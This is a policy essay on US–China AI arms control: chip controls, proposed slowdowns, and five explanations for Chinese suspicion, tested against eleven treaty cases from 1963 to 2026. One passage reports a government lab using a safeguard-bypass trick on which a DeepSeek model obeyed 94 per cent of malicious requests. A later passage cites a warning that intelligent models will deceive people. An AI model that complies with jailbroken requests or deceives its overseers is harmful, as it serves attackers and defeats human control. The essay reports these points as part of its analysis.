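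Mallaby's colleague Chris McGuire, who worked on the chip controls in the Biden White House, debated him in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working* (2026). McGuire expects the controls to hurt China more as new models need more compute. He also argues that China has its own reasons to keep biological weapons away from terrorists, so Washington need not offer it anything in return for cooperating. His *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* recommends a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure. The Carnegie Endowment also rejects any exchange of chips for safety promises, noting that the Chinese delegation in Geneva in 2024 mainly wanted the controls lifted.

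China accepted the Lima pledge while the controls were in force, but the pledge required China to give up little. It is therefore poor evidence that China would accept a more demanding rule without getting something in return. Mallaby's point that China sees the controls as an act of aggression is more relevant to whether it would accept such a rule.

The exchange would be hard to time because chips keep working for years after delivery, even if a government abandons its safety promise the next day. Washington could deliver the chips in instalments, each conditional on inspections, but China might not accept inspections on those terms. China has also been reluctant to buy the chips America has already offered, so they may be a weaker incentive than Mallaby assumes. Another difficulty, which Jack Goldsmith of Harvard Law School raised with Mallaby, is defining what a treaty forbids. A nuclear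 weapon looks different from a power station, but the same AI model can do both harmless and harmful work.

### Whether the lead is worth preserving

Many Americans would agree that their proposals preserve a lead but would not see that as an objection. Anthropic makes the fullest case for this view in *2028*, which argues that the United States and its allies could "lock in a 12-24 month lead". Governments have always needed people to carry out repression, and powerful AI could do much of that work instead. The country with the best model could also use it first against its rivals. If a Chinese company had built Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which finds and combines software flaws by itself, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone had a comparable defence.

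Anthropic adds that Chinese companies take fewer precautions. Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. When CAISI used a common trick to bypass safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Anthropic competes with these companies, but the compliance rates come from CAISI, a government laboratory.

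A lead can also help people outside the leading country. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that the delay before downloadable models catch up with the best private models gives defenders time to prepare, if they have access to those private models. People in other countries benefit only if the leader shares access or fixes widely enough, and it may not share them with a rival.

These are serious reasons for wanting China not to lead. They justify a lead over China better than they justify the largest possible lead, and anyone who gives them concedes China's claim that the limits would preserve an American lead. They are also more useful for defending measures America can take alone than for negotiating agreements, because Beijing will not sign a treaty that treats China's success as the danger.

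Anthropic believes that safety talks go best when America is far ahead, because a large lead gives America influence. Goldstein and Salib's example of the runners suggests that a large lead also removes much of the leader's reason to stop, even though it can give the leader room to slow down. A Chinese official can also use the argument about Mythos against America, because an American company did build that model first.

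## Why officials read restraint this way: the explanations compared

Beijing has objected to proposals that would have constrained China, such as the 1963 test ban, and to others that would have constrained it very little, such as the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. The terms of a proposal therefore explain only part of the reaction. Five competing explanations could account for the rest, and they lead to very different advice about what, if anything, Washington should offer.

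### What Americans say and do

Chinese officials may be drawing conclusions from American conduct. They need no theory of history to decide that Washington wants to stay ahead, because Jake Sullivan said so in 2022 and Trump, Bessent and Rubio have said so since. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University reasons this way in the interview with Guancha.cn, finding a "very stable consensus" that China is the main rival, despite quarrels between Republicans and Democrats and between chipmakers and AI developers. Americans argue about how to compete and how much to sacrifice, but not about whether to compete. An official who agrees with Cai will care little which president or company makes a proposal.

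*Global Times* used similar evidence against Amodei in September 2026. It called his essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026).

If American conduct is the main cause of Chinese suspicion, Beijing's objections should grow when Washington adds controls or names dominance as its goal, and weaken when Americans give something up themselves. Washington could then reduce the suspicion by binding its own companies first. But Beijing was complaining about "man-made barriers" to AI ten months before the first chip controls, so the controls cannot be the whole cause.

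### Memory of the nuclear dispute

The suspicion may also predate current American policy. On this view, Chinese officials learned in the 1960s that leading powers use treaties to protect their lead, and they taught this to their successors, who now apply it to AI. The lesson has been easy to pass on because the foreign ministry's arms-control department also coordinates its AI policy.

The armed forces have taught something similar. War on the Rocks reports that the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, an authoritative Chinese text, describes arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers try to protect their advantages. Chinese experts dismissed President Obama's calls for nuclear disarmament as "hollow talk", even though the prospects for arms control looked much better then than they do now. McGuire adds that leading Chinese military strategists think Soviet concessions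 in arms-control talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline.

In its 2025 white paper, China's State Council Information Office still explains the Chinese bomb as a response to "nuclear threats and blackmail" and a way to break the nuclear monopoly. An official who accepts this history has reason to think defiance works, because China rejected the test ban, built the bomb, and later became one of the five recognised nuclear powers.

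McGuire thinks part of the problem is that Chinese leaders never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The crisis gave American and Soviet leaders a direct sense of how close they had come to catastrophe, and within nine months they had agreed on an emergency hotline and the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

This is plausible, but the test ban is an awkward example. Kennedy privately described its main purpose as stopping or delaying the Chinese bomb, so Beijing has good reason to remember it differently. Chinese leaders had also faced nuclear danger, but as the much weaker side, and concluded that they needed a bomb.

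If memory were the main cause, officials would remain suspicious for years even if American behaviour improved. But memory is a poor explanation for why China joined so many treaties in the 1990s, when many of the officials who remembered the 1960s were still alive.

### Being behind

The objection may have little to do with China in particular, because countries that are behind tend to make it. India used it against the recognised nuclear powers, including China, during the test-ban talks of 1996. American officials made a similar objection in 2008, when China and Russia proposed a space treaty that would not have restricted China's own anti-satellite missiles.

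In a commentary, the Carnegie Endowment (2020) argued that China's interests would come to align with arms control as its power grew. It said that competition with the United States would last a long time, and that neither country would gain from leaving that competition completely unregulated.

Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research company Omdia, applies the same reasoning to AI. According to the Greek news site enikos.gr, which summarised a Guardian article from September 2026, Su thinks Beijing treats AI as essential to national sovereignty and will not risk its progress in closing the gap. In Su's view, Beijing therefore sees calls for a slowdown as an attempt to make the American advantage permanent.

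The objection should then fade as Chinese models catch up. China might even favour strict limits on countries further behind, just as it came to value the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Chip controls would prolong the objection by keeping China behind.

### Bargaining for chips

McGuire thinks China uses safety talks to bargain for technology. He led American policy on AI and China in the Biden White House and was earlier the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. According to him, Washington sent technical experts to the 2024 Geneva talks to discuss shared dangers, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He concludes that Chinese leaders worry more about falling further behind than about a terrorist with a dangerous model. He argues that they will refuse serious limits as long as they think they can catch up and do not fear punishment for cheating.

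He considers three ways to change this. Washington could loosen the chip controls and hope that China keeps its promises. It could wait for an AI disaster that frightens Beijing. Or, as he recommends, it could tighten the controls until the American lead grows from about eight months to 18 or 24. China would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it, and would comply because it expected better American models to catch any cheating.

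McGuire thus expects China to accept limits once it has fallen far behind, while the Carnegie commentary expects this once China has become stronger. The events of 1963 give McGuire little support. China was then far behind the United States, which was making plans to bomb its nuclear plants, yet it refused the treaty and kept working on the bomb. McGuire could answer that China was little more than a year from its first test and so had good reason to hope it could catch up. He calls two years "an eternity in AI development", but Chinese planners may think in decades, so a two-year gap might not end their hope of catching up in AI.

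His description of the Geneva talks also omits that the Chinese delegation included the internet regulator and the science ministry. Still, China's account confirms that it raised American restrictions there. If bargaining is the main motive, we would expect Beijing to bring up chips whenever the two governments discuss safety, delay concessions, and settle once it gets something in return.

### Binding others while evading the limits

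In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, an article for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg (2026) argue that China actually has a "strong preference" for AI arms control. They write that the United States would enforce a treaty against its own companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. They add that because China is behind in the leading models and in chips, it gains whenever a rule slows everyone else down while it speeds up.

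They compare this to Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations during the Cold War. They also doubt that anyone could verify an AI treaty, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email, and an inspector would see no difference.

The concern about enforcement is reasonable. Outsiders learn much more about American AI companies than about Chinese ones, and China's 1963 disarmament plan and 2008 space treaty both lacked verification. China also promised in 1991 to follow the missile export rules but later sold missile parts and production equipment.

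Other evidence counts against them. According to the State Council Information Office, international inspectors had carried out 701 inspections in China under the Chemical Weapons Convention by the end of 2024, more than in any other member state. Of these, 508 were at civilian industrial plants. The figures come from the Chinese government, but the organisation that sends the inspectors could easily contradict them. They show that China will accept frequent inspections under a treaty that applies the same rules to everyone. They do not prove that China would admit inspectors to its AI companies, because a chemical factory is less sensitive than a weapons laboratory.

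If China had planned to sign agreements and then cheat, it would probably also have been more willing to sign them. Instead, it refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty for 24 years, has refused to negotiate nuclear limits with the United States and Russia, and showed no interest in using Amodei's proposal as a way to slow American companies. Dodge and Hochberg's main example of Chinese arms control is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which sets no limits on AI capability that China could evade.

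Their advice supports the Chinese suspicion more than their history does. They want Washington to deny AI capability to China and its allies "as broadly as possible", and they call multilateral frameworks for governing AI "an attack vector". They write for a private institute, not the American government, but a Chinese official could fairly cite them as Americans who want to keep China behind and see international rules mainly as an obstacle to that.

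### Eleven cases

The five explanations can be checked against China's arms-control record. In the table, "cost" means how far compliance would have changed what China was doing or planned to do, which is partly a matter of judgement.

| Proposal | Was China behind? | Was the burden equal? | Denial measures alongside? | Cost to China | Did China accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Yes, it had no bomb | No, heavier for a state yet to test | Yes | High | No |
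| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Yes, but it had the bomb | No, it favoured China and four others | Yes | Low | Not until 1992 |
| Missile export rules, 1987 | Yes, but it could compete in missile sales | No, heavier for missile sellers | Yes, the rules were one | Lost sales | In stages, 1991 to 2002 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Inspections of industry | Yes |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | Yes, 45 tests to 1,032 | Same rule, but easier for states with more test data | Yes | Fairly high | Signed but not ratified |
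| Three-way nuclear talks, 2019 | Yes | Unknown, as nobody proposed numbers | Yes | Unknown | No, but it agreed to a risk dialogue in 2026 |
| Ban on destructive anti-satellite tests, 2022 | Yes, in most space technology | No, it left out interceptors in orbit | Yes | Moderate | No |
| American declaration on military AI, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Low | No |
| Human control of nuclear decisions, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Very low | Yes |
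| AI incident channel, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Low | Yes |
| Amodei's slowdown, 2026 | Yes | No, it came with chip controls on China | Yes | High | Nobody made a formal offer |

Another country was denying China technology in all these cases, and China was behind in nearly all of them, so neither fact alone can explain why China accepted some proposals and refused others. The severity of the denial measures may still matter, since the 2022 chip controls affected far more of the economy than the 1991 missile sanctions.

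How much China would have had to give up explains its decisions better. It refused the 1963 test ban, which would have required it to give up a lot, and accepted the 2024 rule on nuclear decisions, which required it to give up little. But it also refused two proposals that would have required little, in 1968 and 2023, and signed one that required a lot in 1996.

American conduct explains well why China refused to join the 1963 test ban, and would also explain a refusal of Amodei's slowdown. It does not explain why China signed a test ban in 1996. China's negotiator, Sha Zukang, later said the United States had wanted that ban in order to secure its nuclear superiority, so Beijing can evidently join a treaty even when it suspects the motive behind it.

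Memory could explain why China refused and condemned the 1968 treaty even though it favoured China, but Beijing was also trying to speak for countries without the bomb. China's decisions in 1992 and 1996 are evidence against this explanation, unless the lesson faded and later returned. Johnston's argument that contact with international institutions made Chinese officials more cooperative would explain why it faded, and the American withdrawals from treaties in 2002 and 2019 could explain why it returned.

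China's relative position explains its growing comfort with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the 1996 test ban is a serious problem for this explanation, because China gave up testing while it was still far behind. China's refusal to join three-way talks fits the explanation better, because the American arsenal was still eight times larger than China's even after China had roughly doubled its own.

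Bargaining fits the missile export rules best. China made its pledges before summits or in return for the end of sanctions, and it tied them to arms sales to Taiwan. Bargaining fits the AI agreements of 2024 and 2026 less well, because Washington did not publicly offer to relax chip controls in exchange for either. In 2026 China was also slow to buy the Nvidia chips that Washington had approved, which is odd if it was discussing safety in order to get chips. It may have wanted the controls removed rather than a limited supply on American terms.

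Evasion also fits the missile rules, where China interpreted its promises narrowly. But it is the weakest explanation of the refusals, for the reason already given, and the chemical inspections are also evidence against it.

China had no part in writing the two proposals it refused even though they would have required little of it, a fact that none of the five explanations stresses. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature three years before Beijing took China's seat at the United Nations, and Washington drafted the declaration on military AI by itself. China did belong to the Geneva conference that negotiated the chemical and test-ban treaties, and it issued the 2024 rule on nuclear decisions jointly with the United States. In its white paper, the government complains of "discriminatory and exclusive" rules for emerging technologies that blocs of countries write and then use to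 justify sanctions. But authorship does not explain every decision. China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 although the text had not changed, and it turned down an invitation to help write a three-way nuclear agreement.

### Who compares AI with nuclear weapons

Outside analysts make most of the comparisons between the AI dispute and the nuclear treaties, and Chinese officials seldom make them in public. The foreign ministry did not cite the test ban or the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a warning in its 2021 paper on military AI, in the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 or in its reported answer to Amodei. When *Global Times* called his essay a "Cold War playbook", it was accusing him of containment, not comparing his plan to a treaty. The arguments of 1963 and 2026 are very similar, but that does not prove officials had the old treaties in mind.

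The 2025 white paper comes closest to an official link. In it, the government accuses a few countries with a "small yard with high fences" mentality of restricting developing countries' technology "in the name of nonproliferation". This repeats the old complaint about supplier groups in words that Chinese officials also use about chip controls, but the passage does not mention AI or name a particular group.

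The government has also started to treat AI as a subject of arms control. The Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* compares China's 1995, 2005 and 2025 white papers on arms control. Only the latest has a chapter on emerging fields, which covers AI and technology controls along with space and cyberspace. McGuire is therefore probably right to predict that Beijing would view a limit on Chinese AI as arms control.

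A Chinese article that does mention the Non-Proliferation Treaty in connection with AI rejects the comparison. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the Nuclear Analogy Trap"), trace the comparison mainly to Western figures, naming the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who wanted to control advanced AI as governments control nuclear technology, and Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, who wanted to apply the lessons of nuclear arms control. In July 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, also called for an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

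Su and Jia, who teach at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, think AI resembles solar power more than nuclear power, because it spreads easily and people find new uses for it. Nuclear inspectors know what they are looking for, even if not where it is, but neither regulators nor companies can say in advance what all the dangers of AI will be. They think strict nuclear-style controls would slow innovation and widen the gap between countries that have AI and those that do not. The comparison with solar power suits the use of AI better than the training of frontier models, which requires chips that very few companies can make.

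Su and Jia then warn that talk of AI "proliferation" may remind people of how the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricted nuclear testing by latecomers. This could lead governments to rush to develop AI before a similar rule takes effect, worsening the arms race. China's own history, which they do not mention, supports this point because China tested a bomb before the treaty's cut-off date.

Su and Jia also accuse American hawks of using Cold War comparisons to win support at home for a tougher policy on China. Chinese writers may have their own practical reason to avoid the nuclear comparison. If AI is like a nuclear weapon, it is harder to defend publishing powerful models for anyone to download, as Chinese companies do.

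Other Chinese scholars do use nuclear history, but they take different lessons from it. Zhu Rongsheng and colleagues (2023), in *人工智能的国际安全挑战及其治理* ("The International Security Challenges of AI and Their Governance"), draw on Western accounts of American and Soviet arms control and mention neither the test ban nor the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They credit the long negotiations with producing channels for dialogue, habits of restraint and some trust. They also suggested that China and the United States could agree not to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. Biden and Xi affirmed nearly the same rule in Lima 20 months later.

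### Disagreement among Chinese experts

Chinese experts disagree about whether arms control helps the weaker side. Wu Riqiang of Renmin University in Beijing argues in *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition* that American and Soviet negotiations built confidence and reduced the risk of miscalculation through regular talks and openness about new weapons. He wants China to learn from these negotiations in designing its own approach. The military strategists whom McGuire cites studied the same negotiations and concluded that they had weakened the Soviet Union. According to War on the Rocks, though, even sceptical strategists saw some benefit to China in agreements between Washington and Moscow, because these could lower the risk of nuclear war and limit military spending.

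Distrust of American motives does not always lead to rejecting talks. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025) argue in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* ("The Impact of American Military AI on Strategic Stability between China and the United States", in Chinese) that the United States is developing military AI to preserve its superiority and hegemony. They recommend that China strengthen its own military AI, but also promote a global framework and look for areas of cooperation with Washington.

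Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, has warned that zero-sum competition between China and the United States would be self-destructive, according to Zhu Rongsheng and colleagues. They also cite Zhu Qichao and Long Kun, who argue that the two countries depend on each other too much to treat AI purely as a contest.

Cai's proposals are among the more specific. In August 2026, a month before Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel, Cai proposed that the two countries notify each other of model accidents and serious security incidents, and suggested a rule against using AI to attack hospitals, power grids and nuclear facilities. Neither idea would lift the chip controls or slow Chinese AI.

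None of these scholars defends American motives, but this is weak evidence of what they believe privately, because Chinese academics have little to gain from praising Washington in print. Their published disagreement is about how China should act on its distrust, which they seem freer to debate.

### Fear of losing control

Chinese officials may also mean what they say about the dangers of AI, a possibility that the bargaining and evasion arguments tend to neglect. According to MIRI, China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council in 2023 that people must be able to press "the stop button" at critical moments. In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned in Davos that reckless competition among countries could become a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores.

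Some Chinese scientists have gone much further. Zeng Yi signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, and has told the Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. Andrew Yao has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. Both help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association. Zeng's signature is notable because a pause is the kind of limit that would do most to preserve an American lead, but he signed as an individual. MIRI selected these statements to argue for international coordination, so they do not show how common such views are in China.

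Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia, thinks Amodei and the Chinese government have more in common than many people assume, enikos.gr reports. Amodei's first essay and China's new AI safety framework both cover autonomous agents, cyberattacks and self-improving AI. But Wagner was comparing their views of the risks, and they could agree on those and still disagree about who should slow down. A Carnegie Endowment researcher in the same article said that Chinese companies carry out fewer voluntary tests than American ones, and that neither government appeared ready for a serious loss of control.

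Fear of AI can strengthen officials' objection to American proposals. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, accused the United States in September 2026 of using AI to hold others back. He also warned that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten China's political system and critical infrastructure, according to The Korea Times. For an official who thinks like this, American AI is one of the main dangers. A plan that makes AI development safer while keeping the United States ahead would reduce his fear of unsafe AI but not his fear of AI in American hands.

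### Why the explanations are hard to separate

An official can hold several of these motives at once. A diplomat might have learned suspicion from older colleagues, found it confirmed in Sullivan's speech, wanted China to catch up, and hoped to leave the talks with fewer chip controls. Chinese leaders may also have supported the same decision for different reasons.

The archives do not help much. Historians know what Kennedy told his National Security Council in January 1963 because the United States later released the records. They have no comparable record of what China's leaders said when they decided to sign the test ban in 1996, so they have to rely on the recollections of participants such as Sha, who had reputations to protect. Both governments' internal papers on the AI cases are closed.

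Eleven cases are also very few for comparing five explanations, and they are not independent. Chinese diplomats who worked on one treaty often worked on the next, and an American withdrawal in 2002 could still affect a decision in 2019. All the AI agreements that China has accepted required little of it, so none shows how it would respond to a demanding limit that applied equally to China and the United States. The 1996 nuclear test ban is the closest example of such a limit, but China signed it more than 30 years after it had built the bomb.

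A real offer would reveal more than further study of official statements. Suppose Washington proposed a ceiling on AI capability somewhat above the best models of both countries, with inspectors in both and no change to the chip controls. If China mainly wants chips, it would probably refuse or ask for them in return. If it mainly wants to catch up, it would have good reason to accept, since the United States would have to stop at the ceiling while China caught up. If it plans to cheat, it would probably accept the ceiling but resist the inspectors, though it might resist them for fear of spying even if it planned to comply. Washington could test how much historical memory and American authorship matter by inviting China to help draft the text from the beginning.
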